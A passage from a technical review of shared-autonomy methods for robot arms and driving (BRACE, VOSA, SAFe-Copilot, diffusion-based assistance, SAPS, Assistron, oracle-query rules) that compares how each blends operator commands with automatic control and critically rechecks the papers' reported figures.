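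| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 | 0.63 |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 | 0.89 |

BRACE did best on every measure. Participants also rated it highly, though a few preferred no help. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the satisfaction to a display that showed which goal the system had inferred and how much it was helping, so the ratings don't reflect the control method alone.

On average, γ was 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Farhadi and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theory. But they trained BRACE with a penalty for helping far from a target and a reward for helping near the predicted one, and the reward grew with the probability of the predicted goal. The network would probably have learned this pattern whether or not the theorem was true.

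The other two tests used simulated operators. In one, a two-jointed arm had to reach targets while random noise disturbed the operator's commands. BRACE reached 4.8 goals a minute, compared with 3.7 for IDA and 2.4 without help. Farhadi and colleagues note that this test involved noisy commands, not uncertainty about the goal.

The goal was highly uncertain in the last test, where a simulated arm had to put a cube into one of three similar bins and only the operator knew which. BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, Reddy and colleagues' controller 74% and IDA 68%. IDA's low score is unsurprising, since its original rule lets it step in only when doing so would help with every possible goal.

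In a maze with 15 goals, BRACE's advantage over a version that relied on a single best guess of the goal also grew with uncertainty, as the second theorem predicts. BRACE improved the success rate by 1.1% when entropy was low, 4.3% when it was high, and 13.1% in scenes with multiple targets. However, the simpler version also kept its inference fixed, so some of this gain may come from joint training.

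### When the goal is not on the list

All of these controllers assign probabilities to a list of goals. If the operator's true goal isn't on the list, its probability is zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. The probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1, so the controller can assign a high probability to a wrong goal just because it fits the operator's commands better than the others do.

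Suppose the controller has not detected a glass that is straight ahead, between the cup and the bottle. The operator reaches for the glass, but their hand wobbles 9 degrees to the left. As before, the controller's belief that the operator wants the cup jumps to 90%, and it starts pulling the arm towards the cup.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this situation in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, with 18 people and a real robot arm. Participants had to grasp an object placed behind and between two others, but one controller's list contained only the two in front.

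Participants took longer with this controller than when they steered the arm alone, and they rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 without help. Nobody preferred it. As they tried to steer between the two objects, the controller pulled the arm towards one and then the other, and one participant complained that the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop".

This controller made matters worse by calculating confidence with a weight of 0.7 on how close the gripper was to an object and only 0.3 on whether the operator was steering towards it. An operator reaching between two listed objects has to bring the gripper close to both, so confidence stayed high even when the operator steered elsewhere.

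Belsare and colleagues capped the controller's share at 0.8 so that operators could always resist. But if the operator and controller push equally hard in opposite directions, a share of 0.8 still moves the arm the controller's way. The operator can overcome the controller only because steering away also lowers the controller's confidence, which reduces its share.

VOSA builds its list of possible goals using a camera on the robot's wrist. An object detector counts the objects in view, and a clustering program groups the camera's depth measurements into that number of objects. The centre of each group becomes a possible goal, and the list changes as people add or remove objects. VOSA is otherwise identical to the controller with the fixed list.

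With all three objects on the list, the same blending rule worked well. VOSA was significantly faster than the controller with the incomplete list and needed less joystick input. Most participants preferred VOSA, although 38% preferred to steer the arm alone. In a simpler task where the fixed list was correct, VOSA was about as fast as the controller that used the list.

An outdated list did much less harm than an incomplete one. In a third task, someone kept putting new drinks on the table while the participant stocked a shelf. The fixed list gradually became wrong, but the controller using it was much faster than steering alone, and VOSA was not significantly better. The most important factor seems to be whether the wrong goals are in the operator's way.

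VOSA only partly solves the problem. Belsare and colleagues assumed that the detector always counts the objects correctly, and they gave the system the places where objects could be put down. The list of possible goals also depends on which objects the camera detects, so it leaves out goals such as pushing a cup aside.

A designer could also add "something else" to the list and treat every steering direction as equally likely under it. Under Farhadi and colleagues' model of steering, if the cup, the bottle and "something else" start with equal probabilities, one push straight ahead would raise the probability of "something else" to 47%, and three would raise it to 74%. The controller could then leave the steering to the operator instead of choosing between two wrong objects. However, people who want a listed object but steer badly would get help more slowly. Minimal correction mostly avoids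 the problem because it needs no list. Learning tasks the controller has never seen before is even harder.

### Comparing intentions in words

A list of destinations cannot capture many of drivers' intentions. For example, a driver who brakes hard may want to let a fire engine pass.

*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a large AI model, OpenAI's o3, to describe a driver's intentions in words. The system first translates the driver's actions into short descriptions such as "strong" braking or steering "to the left", and reduces the automatic planner's path to a label such as "stop" or "drive forward". The model receives these with three recent camera images and information about the driver, such as where they are looking. It infers what the driver probably wants, then picks the driver's plan, the planner's plan or a third one.

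In one example, an open car door blocks the lane and the driver steers left to get around it while another car approaches. Averaging the driver's path with a cautious planner's could leave the car partly in the oncoming lane. If the system instead combines the intentions behind the two paths, it can, for instance, let the oncoming car pass before going around the door.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system in simulation with an artificial driver whose plans were right 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The system accepted every correct plan. It became worse at rejecting wrong ones as the driver became less reliable, and with the least reliable driver, one in five accepted plans was wrong.

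They also collected 38 responses to an online survey about 40 driving scenarios, and report that participants agreed with the system's plan in 92% of cases. That figure seems generous because it includes the 6.6% of answers in which people had a better plan in mind but found the system's acceptable. In 76.9% of answers people would have proposed the same plan, and in 8.8% they thought the system's was better than their own. Counting only these two groups, agreement is about 86%.

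The survey measured whether people liked the plans, not whether the system had inferred a driver's intention correctly. The respondents saw the same three images and descriptions as the model, and none of them was driving. A test of inference would need drivers who could say whether the system had correctly identified what they intended.

On Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving scenarios, the system asked for human input whenever the automatic planner was uncertain. Across 180 scenarios, the collision rate fell from 46.1% to 38.9%, and route completion rose from 65.5% to 74.2%. But the baseline was the planner driving alone, so the improvement could have come from the human input itself rather than from how the system interpreted it. Testing a version that simply obeyed the human whenever it asked for input would have helped separate the two.

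## Steering a pretrained policy

Some pretrained robot policies can open a drawer or put a cup on a plate without an operator's help. A controller built on such a policy doesn't need a list of goals, because it has learned from demonstrations how to move competently. The operator can leave most of the task to the controller and redirect it where it goes wrong, which should take less effort than controlling the robot throughout.

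Steering a pretrained policy works best when the person and the policy make different mistakes. A person sees at once that a gripper is about to miss a cup, but moving and turning a robot arm with a joystick is slow and awkward. A pretrained policy coordinates the whole arm easily but may close the gripper too early. In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that such policies often understand the task and approach the right object, then fail when they have to grasp, insert or release something. They cite RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots, where π0.5, a leading policy, succeeded only 47% of the time.

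### Adding noise and removing it

Many of these policies are *diffusion models*. During training, engineers take an expert's action, add a known amount of noise, and train a network to estimate that noise. After k steps of added noise, the action is

$$a_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\; a_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\varepsilon$$

where a₀ is the expert's action, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k rises to its maximum, K. To choose an action, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, until it arrives at something an expert might have done in that situation.

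A diffusion model used like this would ignore the operator. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun et al., 2023) therefore starts from the operator's action. Its method, *partial diffusion*, adds noise to that action for only some of the K steps and then uses the network to remove it, which pulls the action towards expert behaviour.

Suppose the operator steers at 0.5. If ᾱ is 0.64 when the controller stops adding noise, the command is scaled to 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the operator's choice still has some influence. If ᾱ is 0.01, the command is scaled to 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of almost 1, so the network produces whatever experts usually do.

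The designer sets γ, the share of the K steps. At γ = 0 the machine carries out the operator's commands unchanged, and at γ = 1 the commands have no effect. In a simple test, a simulated operator trying to reach the left of two targets succeeded in two of ten attempts without help. With moderate values of γ, it succeeded most of the time. With γ close to 1, the movements became smooth and efficient, but half of them ended at the wrong target.

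Training the policy requires only demonstrations, whereas the reinforcement-learning controllers of Reddy and colleagues and of Schaff and Walter also need a reward and usually a surrogate operator. Yoneda and colleagues removed the goal from the demonstrations before training, so the controller learned how experts fly but not where any particular flight was going.

With γ at 0.4, a noisy surrogate operator's success rate on the lunar lander rose from 21% to 68%, and a laggy one's rose from 21% to 75%. In a second task, the operator had to push a block into one of two zones. A surrogate that gave no input reached the correct zone 41% of the time and ran out of time 7% of the time, so it pushed the block into the wrong zone in about 53% of trials. If the operator hesitates, a controller of this kind selects a goal without instructions.

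Seventeen people also flew the lander. Their success rate rose from 1.8% to 32.4%, but they still crashed on 61% of attempts. Schaff and Walter's participants landed 90% of the time with a residual controller, though the tests may have differed in difficulty. When people used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts, success rose from 89% to 100% and attempts took about a third less time.

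### FlashBack: one step instead of many

Removing noise gradually means running the network many times for every action. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with a single run. It first trains a "teacher" model that removes noise in many small steps, then a "student", called a consistency model, that removes it all in one step. The student learns to do this by giving the same final answer for two points on the same denoising path.

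FlashBack treats the operator's command as an expert action that already contains some noise, and it also adds none of its own. The designer chooses how much noise to assume. If that amount is small, the controller stays close to the operator's command.

On the lander, an action took about 1 to 2 milliseconds to compute, compared with 10 to 19 for the earlier method. This speedup is less impressive than the gain in success. By Sun and colleagues' own figures, the earlier method could already produce more than 50 actions a second on this task, although they write that the computation needed for diffusion had made real-time shared autonomy all but impossible.

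| Task and surrogate operator | Alone | Many-step diffusion | FlashBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, laggy | 40.0% | 75.7% | 87.7% |
| Lander, noisy | 26.0% | 55.7% | 85.0% |
| Lander, slow | 75.3% | 92.7% | 80.3% |
| Peg insertion, laggy | 39.3% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| Peg insertion, noisy | 24.0% | 28.3% | 71.7% |
| Charger plug, laggy | 22.0% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Charger plug, noisy | 17.0% | 0% | 36.7% |

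The charger has to fit into its socket with half a millimetre to spare. Operators sometimes inserted it alone, but never with the many-step controller's help, under any of ten noise settings. That controller is therefore a weak baseline for this task, and FlashBack's improvement over the unaided operator is the fairer measure.

The landing pad was also in a fixed place, so this test provides little evidence of how well FlashBack follows a goal that only the operator knows.

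Sun and colleagues claim that their approach guarantees a correction to the nearest expert action, but their formula doesn't quite support this. It weights every expert action by how likely that action, with noise added, is to have produced the operator's command, so common actions count for more than rare ones. Suppose experts in some situation steer left, at −1, nine times out of ten and right, at +1, once, and the operator steers slightly right, at 0.3. The nearest expert action is +1, but the formula gives −1 extra weight because it is more common.

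| Assumed noise (standard deviation) | Weight on "right" | Weight on "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 83% |

When the assumed noise is 1.0, following the denoising path to its end also leads to the left, even though the expert action on the right is nearer. The policy is therefore more likely to override an operator who wants to do something the experts rarely did, even when the demonstrations include it.

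A second version of FlashBack reduces this risk by predicting where the operator's command would take the machine next and using the direction of that change as a clue to the operator's intention. Its success rate stayed fairly steady when the designer overestimated the noise. The prediction is less useful when the commands are very erratic.

Ten people tried this version on a real robot arm, inserting two kinds of peg while watching through a side-mounted camera. Two operators had recorded the 180 demonstrations in an hour. Participants succeeded in 50 of 60 trials (83.3%) with the controller and 40 of 60 (66.7%) without it. Sun and colleagues left many-step diffusion out of this test because they could not get it to work reliably on the task.

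### DiSCo: planning from past commands

It is hard to tell what an operator is doing from a single command. A driver who steers left for a moment may be turning or avoiding a pothole, and the last few seconds of steering usually help distinguish the two. *DiSCo* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a diffusion model to plan a sequence of actions consistent with the operator's past actions.

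DiSCo borrows *inpainting* from image editing, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. It treats the operator's actions as the known part of a sequence, and the model fills in the rest. It also seeds the diffusion process with those actions, so the plan doesn't start from pure noise. According to the project's website, *disco shared autonomy*, it plans over a receding horizon, which normally means executing only the start of each plan before making a new one.

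Designers can adjust how closely the plan follows the experts, how closely it follows the operator, and how responsive the machine feels. Responsiveness needs its own setting because a plan that fits the last few seconds of commands too closely will carry on with the old manoeuvre when the operator suddenly changes their mind.

Wang and colleagues report substantial improvements with DiSCo in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists success rates of 47.1% for driving to one of four goals, 80% for choosing a block and 42% for a task with drawers. It lists no rates for unassisted operators, so these figures don't show how much DiSCo helped.

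### SAPS: mixing the finished actions

FlashBack trains a separate controller for each task. A *vision-language-action model* is a much larger policy that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions, and it can attempt many tasks. One example, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, generates actions by *flow matching*, a method closely related to diffusion. The model learns which way to push a noisy action at each moment to turn it into a plausible one.

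*SAPS*, by four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, leaves such a model unchanged and mixes its finished action with the operator's command:

$$a = \alpha\, a^{C} + (1-\alpha)\, a^{E}$$

This is ordinary blending, applied to the three directions of movement and the three of rotation. When the operator gives no input, α is 1 and the policy is in full control. Otherwise, one of three rules sets α.

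- Under *takeover*, α is 0, so the robot executes the operator's command alone.
- Under *equal blending*, α is 0.5.
- Under the *cosine* rule, α depends on how well the two commands agree in direction.

With θ for the angle between the two commands, the cosine rule is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

| Angle between the commands | Policy's weight | Operator's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 99.8% | 0.2% |
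| 60° | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 180° (opposite) | 0.2% | 99.8% |

If the operator steers in roughly the direction the policy is already going, the policy handles the details. If the operator steers against it, the operator's command overrides the policy's, so opposite commands no longer cancel out.

But the angle contains no information about speed. An operator who wants the arm to continue more slowly might push gently in the same direction, and the rule would give 99.8% of the weight to the policy's faster movement. Letting go of the joystick gives the policy full control, so the operator has to push against the policy to slow the arm.

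The gripper follows a separate rule and closes if either the operator or the policy commands it to. The operator can always start a grasp, but can't open the gripper while the policy is holding the wrong object. By contrast, a shake of the head always opens the wearable hand that Koczy and colleagues built.

#### Results in simulation

The first experiment tested π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a package of cream cheese moved away from its usual position. When the package was at least 15 centimetres away, the policy succeeded 22.9% of the time, often reaching for the usual position instead. With an operator's corrections, the success rate was 87.9% under equal blending and 90.0% under the cosine rule.

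LIBERO-PRO changes the tasks more drastically, by swapping objects around or replacing the one the robot has to move. The researchers chose ten of its tasks and the two kinds of change they considered hardest.

| | Success | Time (s) | Steps with operator input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 15.0% | 30.7 | 0% |
| Operator alone | 98.8% | 46.0 | 100% |
| Takeover | 93.2% | 13.2 | 11.7% |
| Equal blending | 92.6% | 11.1 | 10.8% |
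| Cosine rule | 97.4% | 13.0 | 30.0% |

The paper's claim that SAPS improves success "by up to 82%" appears to come from this table. Success rises from 15.0% with the policy driving alone to 97.4% with SAPS, a gain of 82 percentage points. Compared with an operator driving alone, SAPS saves time and effort but doesn't improve success.

The result supports steering a pretrained policy in general more strongly than it supports the cosine rule. Takeover doesn't use the policy while the operator is active, yet it did about as well as equal blending, so most of the benefit must come from the policy continuing between corrections rather than from how the two commands are mixed. The cosine rule had the highest success rate of the three, but its operator used a gamepad, while the other two rules were tested with a keyboard. The gamepad might explain both the higher success rate and the greater operator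 input.

In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, each run consists of five small tasks in a row. π0.5 already did well here without help, completing 91.3% of the tasks it attempted and all five in 63.3% of runs. The cosine rule raised these figures to 94.9% and 76.7%, with operator input on 13.7% of steps. The second increase is only four runs out of 30 (23 instead of 19), which could easily be chance. The operator alone never completed all five tasks within the benchmark's short time limit, but did so in 46.7% of runs when given three times as long.

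Two methods that steer the policy from inside its sampling process, ITPS and DynaGuide, made π0.5 slightly worse on CALVIN. On an older, weaker diffusion policy, ITPS had raised success from 45% to 66% and DynaGuide to 80%, while the cosine rule reached 93%. The researchers argue, plausibly, that when a policy is usually right, a steering signal that isn't aimed precisely at its mistakes will mostly disturb correct movements.

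#### Results on a real robot

| Task (20 trials each) | Policy alone | Operator alone | Equal blending | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a marker off a plate | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a drawer | 25% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a cabinet door | 5% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Operators used a gamepad with both rules here, so the comparison is cleaner. The cosine rule succeeded in 59 of 60 trials and equal blending in 56, and the entire difference came from the drawer trials.

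The operator alone never failed. Shared control was faster than the operator alone on the marker task but not significantly different on the other two. In simulation, the operator had to judge depth from camera images, which probably made working alone unusually slow. Shared control reduced operator input by 30–50%, but the operator was still active at least half of the time.

Only two people operated the robots in these benchmarks, and each benchmark's results come from just one of them, so the results don't measure how much performance varies between operators.

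### Assistron: steering inside the model

Song and colleagues also leave π0.5 unchanged, but their system, Assistron, uses the operator's command while the model is still generating its action. The operator first says what the robot should do, for example "put the grape in the drawer", and the policy moves the arm on its own. When the robot is about to grasp or release something, Assistron suspends the policy's gripper command and prompts the operator to take part. The operator can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

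A small network uses wrist camera images to predict whether contact is near. It was right on 81.2% of test images. Assistron requests help only if the network predicts contact and the policy is about to open or close the gripper, which avoids needless interruptions.

During an intervention, Assistron treats the operator's command u as a noisy measurement of the action a that the operator has in mind, and applies Bayes' rule:

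$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\, p(a)$$

Here p(a) is the probability distribution over actions the policy might generate, and p(u | a) describes how far a command is likely to be from the intended action. If the designer assumes that commands are precise, the operator gets more control. The exact calculation would be too slow, so Assistron approximates it by moving the action slightly towards the command at each generation step.

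Combining the operator's command with the policy by Bayes' rule can work better than averaging the two. Suppose the arm has to go around a bottle, and the policy is equally likely to pass on the left or the right, at 10 centimetres per second with a standard deviation of 2. The operator pushes right at 4, and the designer has assumed that the operator's error has a standard deviation of 5. If the policy generates a movement to the left, equal blending moves the arm slowly left at 3, towards the bottle. Bayes' rule gives a 94% probability to passing on the right, and the arm then moves right at about 9, so the operator only has to indicate a side.

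On the task of putting a grape in a drawer, Song and colleagues' method produced significantly shorter arm movements than linear blending or the joystick alone, and was significantly faster than the joystick.

They also tried partial diffusion on π0.5, but the arm moved erratically, with typical accelerations about four times as high as with Assistron. At each time step, the model generates 32 numbers together, but the robot uses only eight. The operator's command provides values for those eight, and filling in the other 24 with random noise breaks the relationships the model has learned. Partial diffusion therefore doesn't carry over easily from small policies to a model like this one.

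Seventeen beginners used the full system to rearrange a table to match a picture, with five tasks and a limit of seven minutes.

| | Tasks completed | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands only | 13.7% | Always ran out |
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 |

As with SAPS on the real robot, people were at least as successful alone as with the policy. Assistron also took slightly longer, although participants rated it as quicker. They used the joystick or spoke for 183 of the 324.5 seconds (56.5%). This is 40% less than the active control time with the joystick alone, although Song and colleagues describe it as half. Participants found Assistron less mentally and physically demanding, but they trusted it less.

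Song and colleagues found that people who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron (correlation 0.76). This may be true, but the calculation exaggerates the relationship because time saved is the joystick time minus the Assistron time. Anyone who had an unlucky attempt with the joystick therefore appears both slow and much improved.

### When the operator wants something the policy has not learned

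All of these methods depend on what the policy learned in training. Yoneda and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrations include whatever the operator wants to do. Song and colleagues assume that corrections lie within the range of actions the policy might generate, but acknowledge that people's corrections may not.

Suppose every demonstration passed the bottle on the right, so the policy always moves right, at a mean of 10 centimetres per second, again with a standard deviation of 2. The operator wants to pass on the left and pushes left at 10 centimetres per second.

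| Rule | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| Takeover | Moves left at 10 |
| Cosine rule | Moves left at almost 10 |
| Equal blending | Stands still |
| Bayes' rule, assumed operator error of 5 | Moves right at 7.2 |
| Bayes' rule, assumed operator error of 1 | Moves left at 6 |

The Bayesian rule treats a command as a clumsy attempt at something familiar. This helps an unsteady operator who wants a familiar movement, and the rule did best when the policy had already learned both ways around the bottle. It can do worst when a skilled operator wants something new, because it then interferes with a deliberate command. Assuming a smaller operator error gives the operator more control but corrects less of the unsteadiness. Partial diffusion has the same difficulty, and Sun and colleagues warn that training on very uniform demonstrations could lead FlashBack to reject safe but unconventional movements.

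With takeover or the cosine rule, the operator can always push the arm somewhere unfamiliar to the policy, but once the operator lets go, the policy resumes and may move the arm straight back. The SAPS paper identifies this kind of case, where the policy is confidently wrong, as a weakness of blending operator input with the policy. The operator has to keep overriding the policy, which is close to controlling the arm the whole time.

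In the LIBERO-PRO tests, operators rescued a policy that succeeded only 15% of the time by giving input on 11–30% of steps. Those tasks put familiar objects in new places or combined them in new ways. The policy could already pick things up and put them down, so the operator only had to show it which object or location to target. If a task had required a kind of movement missing from the training data, the policy would have had nothing useful to add between corrections.

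*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that assist with single actions. These methods improve how the robot carries out each movement, but they don't infer the person's intended task or plan its steps, and they may perform poorly on tasks outside the training data.

Language partly solves this, because an operator can give a vision-language-action model a new instruction. In one of Song and colleagues' trials, the operator had the robot open a drawer and then told it to put the grape inside. The arm stayed at the drawer until the operator pulled it away with the joystick, and then the policy went to fetch the grape. The policy could do both tasks and needed help only with the transition. Song and colleagues acknowledge that local corrections can't reliably fix more serious errors, such as when the policy misinterprets the instruction or heads for the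 wrong part of the room.

One proposal is to detect when the operator's commands fall outside the policy's range and switch to plain teleoperation. This would stop the controller from resisting those commands, but a detector that can't distinguish an unusual intention from a shaky hand would also withdraw help from the people who need it most.

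## Recovering the operator's hidden choices

Researchers disagree about whether operators' behaviour reveals enough about their choices. Dragan and Srinivasa favour inferring goals, arguing that people show what they want as they move, with no extra effort. McMahan and colleagues argue that a user's goal is internal and hard to deduce in most real environments. If so, a controller sometimes has to ask the operator or hand over control.

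Timing matters as much as accuracy. A driver's steering will eventually show which exit they want, but perhaps only after the car should have changed lanes. Suppose the controller gives its best guess a probability b of being right, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c. If the answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile when

$$c < (1-b)\,L$$

At 50/50, a question may cost up to half as much as a mistake, and at 90/10 only a tenth as much.

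By this measure, there was little to gain from asking in Cases, the automaton in which the operator's side takes a random branch, because a wrong guess there causes only one failed step. Missing a motorway exit is much worse, and finding out where the driver wanted to go is not much use once the car has missed it.

The controller can ask the operator in ordinary language. Chen, Fried and Topcu propose this in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, for a game in which a person and a program take turns moving a shared token towards a common objective. Avraham and Mirsky study a narrower question, in which the controller asks only which action to take.

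### Teachers and experts

Avraham and Mirsky call the source of advice an *oracle*. It takes the states of both sides and returns a set of recommended actions. They compare two types, a *teacher* and an *expert*:

$$O_{\text{teacher}} = \Big\{\underset{a \in A^{C}}{\arg\max}\; G(s^{C}, a)\Big\} \qquad O_{\text{expert}} = \Big\{\underset{a \in A^{E}}{\arg\max}\; R(s^{E}, a)\Big\}$$

As before, C is the controller and E is the operator. G is the best total return still possible after the controller takes action a, so the teacher considers the whole run. R is the operator's immediate reward, so the expert looks only one step ahead and knows only the operator's side. The expert also names one of the operator's actions, which the controller may not be able to take.

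In the operating theatre, an expert would know which instrument the surgeon wants next. A teacher would also know what is left on the robot's tray and how the rest of the operation should go.

An operator who answers "What will you do next?" is an expert in this sense. Teachers are much rarer, because few people know both what the operator plans to do and how the controller works. The results with the expert therefore better indicate what a controller could gain by asking its operator for the next action.

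### Three rules for when to ask

Constant questions would wear out any operator, so Avraham and Mirsky test three rules for when to ask. The first uses entropy, here a measure of how undecided the controller's network is between actions. With p(a) for the probability that the network gives to action a, and o for a possible answer, the controller asks if

$$H(s) - \sum_{o} p(o)\,H(s \mid o) > \beta_{\text{ent}}, \qquad H(s) = -\sum_{a} p(a)\log p(a)$$

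The left side is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer, and β_ent is a threshold. With three equally likely actions, the entropy is 1.58 bits. With probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, it is 0.16 bits. If any answer would remove all the uncertainty, a controller with a threshold of 0.5 bits would ask in the first case but not in the second.

However, the network could be wrong in the second case, and the controller would then make the mistake without querying the oracle. Avraham and Mirsky acknowledge this weakness. The controller also has to estimate the probability of each possible recommendation before it queries the oracle, and it does so with the same network that could be wrong.

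Under the simpler utility rule, the controller takes its preferred action if the network gives that action a probability above a threshold, and asks otherwise. With only two actions and an oracle whose answer is final, this is the entropy rule with a different threshold. Like the entropy rule, it fails to ask when the network is confident but wrong.

The third rule uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to estimate the value of asking and of not asking in each of the controller's states. The controller earns 50 points for a successful step, loses 0.3 for a failed one, and earns another 50 whenever its last five steps have all succeeded. Since the estimates include later rewards, the controller can learn to ask even when the benefit only appears several steps later.

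But the Q-learning rule doesn't penalize the controller for asking questions, so the controller has no direct incentive to ask fewer. This probably explains its behaviour on the lander. Avraham and Mirsky assume that questions have a drawback, but they don't quantify it because it depends on the application.

### Asking on the automata

The table shows the percentage of failed steps. "Constant" means the controller asked at every step, either in training only or in testing too.

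| Test and oracle | Constant, training only | Constant, training and testing | Entropy | Utility | Q-learning, training only | Q-learning, training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, teacher | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Cases, expert | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Strategy, teacher | 53.3 | 1.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 50.2 | 8.3 |
| Strategy, expert | 54.7 | 99.0 | 51.4 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
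| Combination-lock, teacher | 0.2 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Combination-lock, expert | 87.1 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

In Combination-lock, where the correct sequence never changes, a teacher in training was enough.

In Strategy, however, where one step has to fail before the rest can succeed, constant advice from the teacher during training left the failure rate at 53.3%, no better than without any advice. The rate fell to 1.0% only when the controller could also request advice during testing. The controller evidently never learned to fail the necessary step on its own.

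Of the rules not designed to ask at every step, Q-learning came closest to this result. According to Avraham and Mirsky, the controller learned to ask in the state where the failure is necessary. Its failure rate averaged 8.3% with a spread of 17.9 points, so few individual runs were close to the average. The rule seems to have either solved the problem in a given run or missed it completely. If about one run in seven failed on half its steps and the others on 1%, the average and spread would be nearly the same as those reported.

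On Combination-lock, the entropy rule's result of 39.6%, with a spread of 53.8 points, is likewise an average of runs that fell into the trap and runs that never failed. With only five runs per setting, one more success or failure would have moved the average by about 20 points.

None of this helped with Cases, the only test built around a hidden choice. Avraham and Mirsky point out that advice during training can't help with a random branch. Advice during testing could, but even when the teacher advised constantly, the failure rate barely changed.

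This may be because G, in the teacher's formula, depends on the controller's state and not on the operator's, so the teacher's advice can't vary by branch. The teacher could rate both paths as equally good, in which case the network would have to guess and would fail as often as it did alone. The expert's formula includes the operator's state, yet its failure rate was 0.77%. For whatever reason, neither oracle seems to have given the controller information about which branch the operator had taken.

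The text doesn't always match the tables for these results. Avraham and Mirsky write that constant questions in training improved the results on Strategy, but the failure rate was higher with the questions (53.3%) than without them (47.1%). They give the utility rule's failure rate on Combination-lock as 0.39% in the text and 0.99% in the table. They also describe the Q-learning rule's improvement on Strategy as a fall from 52.55%, which is the utility rule's figure. Only the first discrepancy affects the conclusions, because it concerns whether advice in training is enough.

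### Why correct advice can mislead

When the controller followed the expert throughout Strategy, it failed on 99.0% of steps, about twice as often as a controller that chose at random. Strategy requires a failed action, but an expert that looks only one step ahead will always prefer an action that works immediately. A random controller sometimes takes the necessary failing action by accident.

Suppose the surgeon could use either a clamp or a retractor now, but will need a clamp for the rest of the operation. The robot has only one clamp and can't get it back after handing it over. A colleague who knows only the surgeon's preferences might recommend the clamp. The next step would succeed, but every later step would fail for lack of a clamp. The robot should offer the retractor, even though the colleague would be right about what the surgeon would like next.

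The 99% is odd, though, because under the agreement formula a step succeeds whenever the operator's side can take the controller's action, and the expert should recommend exactly such actions. The controller must therefore have been unable to carry out most of the expert's recommendations. The definition of an oracle allows this, but Avraham and Mirsky don't explain what the controller does when it happens.

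In Combination-lock, the expert neither helped nor hurt. The failure rate stayed around 87% under every rule, the same as for random play. The step into the trap looks fine to someone who considers only that step.

The controller nevertheless kept asking questions. During training on Combination-lock, it often learned to manage with few questions to a teacher oracle, but continued to ask an expert oracle more often. The entropy and utility rules respond to the controller's uncertainty, which useless answers do not reduce. Avraham and Mirsky conclude that a good rule must also learn when not to rely on the oracle, and suggest that a controller could try to recognise what kind of oracle it has.

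A person could be more helpful than this expert because people can look more than one step ahead. "I want the next exit" gives a controller much more information than "I'm about to steer slightly right." The experiments didn't include questions about goals, so they show the limits of only one type of question.

### Asking on the lander

In the lunar lander, where the controller can only supply or withhold fuel, Avraham and Mirsky report the number of questions as well.

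| | Steps counted as failures | Questions per 200 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 34.3% | 0 | 212.3 |
| Constant, training only | 21.9% | 200 | 205.1 |
| Constant, training and testing | 0% | 200 | 213.1 |
| Entropy | 27.5% | 17.8 | 206.2 |
| Utility | 23.9% | 19.7 | 208.2 |
| Q-learning | 28.6% | 189.7 | 207.6 |

The three rules failed on 24–29% of steps and constant questioning failed on none, although Avraham and Mirsky describe the rules' failure rates in training and testing as very similar to that of constant questioning.

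The first two figures in the Q-learning row also can't both be right if they come from the same runs. A controller that followed the oracle at every step never failed, so one that asked the oracle on about 190 of 200 steps should have failed on at most ten steps, or 5%, not 28.6%.

The second row probably explains both problems. It lists 200 questions for a controller that asked none in testing, so the questions must come from training. If the three rules also stopped asking in testing, they should be compared with the controller that asked constantly in training only, whose figure was 21.9%. The entropy and utility rules would then have done respectably, coming close to that figure with about a tenth of the questions.

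Even so, the benefit of asking questions is uncertain. The failure rates under the three rules varied by 11 to 12 percentage points between runs. With five runs each, none of the differences from the 34.3% failure rate without questions would be statistically significant.

The reward didn't improve either. It was slightly lower under all three rules than without questions, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. The controller could already observe the lander's whole state, so the questions may not have provided any important new information.

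Avraham and Mirsky presented this work at an IEEE conference on AI and data analytics in June 2025 and don't appear to have published a follow-up. They had planned to let a single reinforcement-learning algorithm choose between acting and asking, and to study oracles that deliberately mislead the controller.

### Handing over control at a fork

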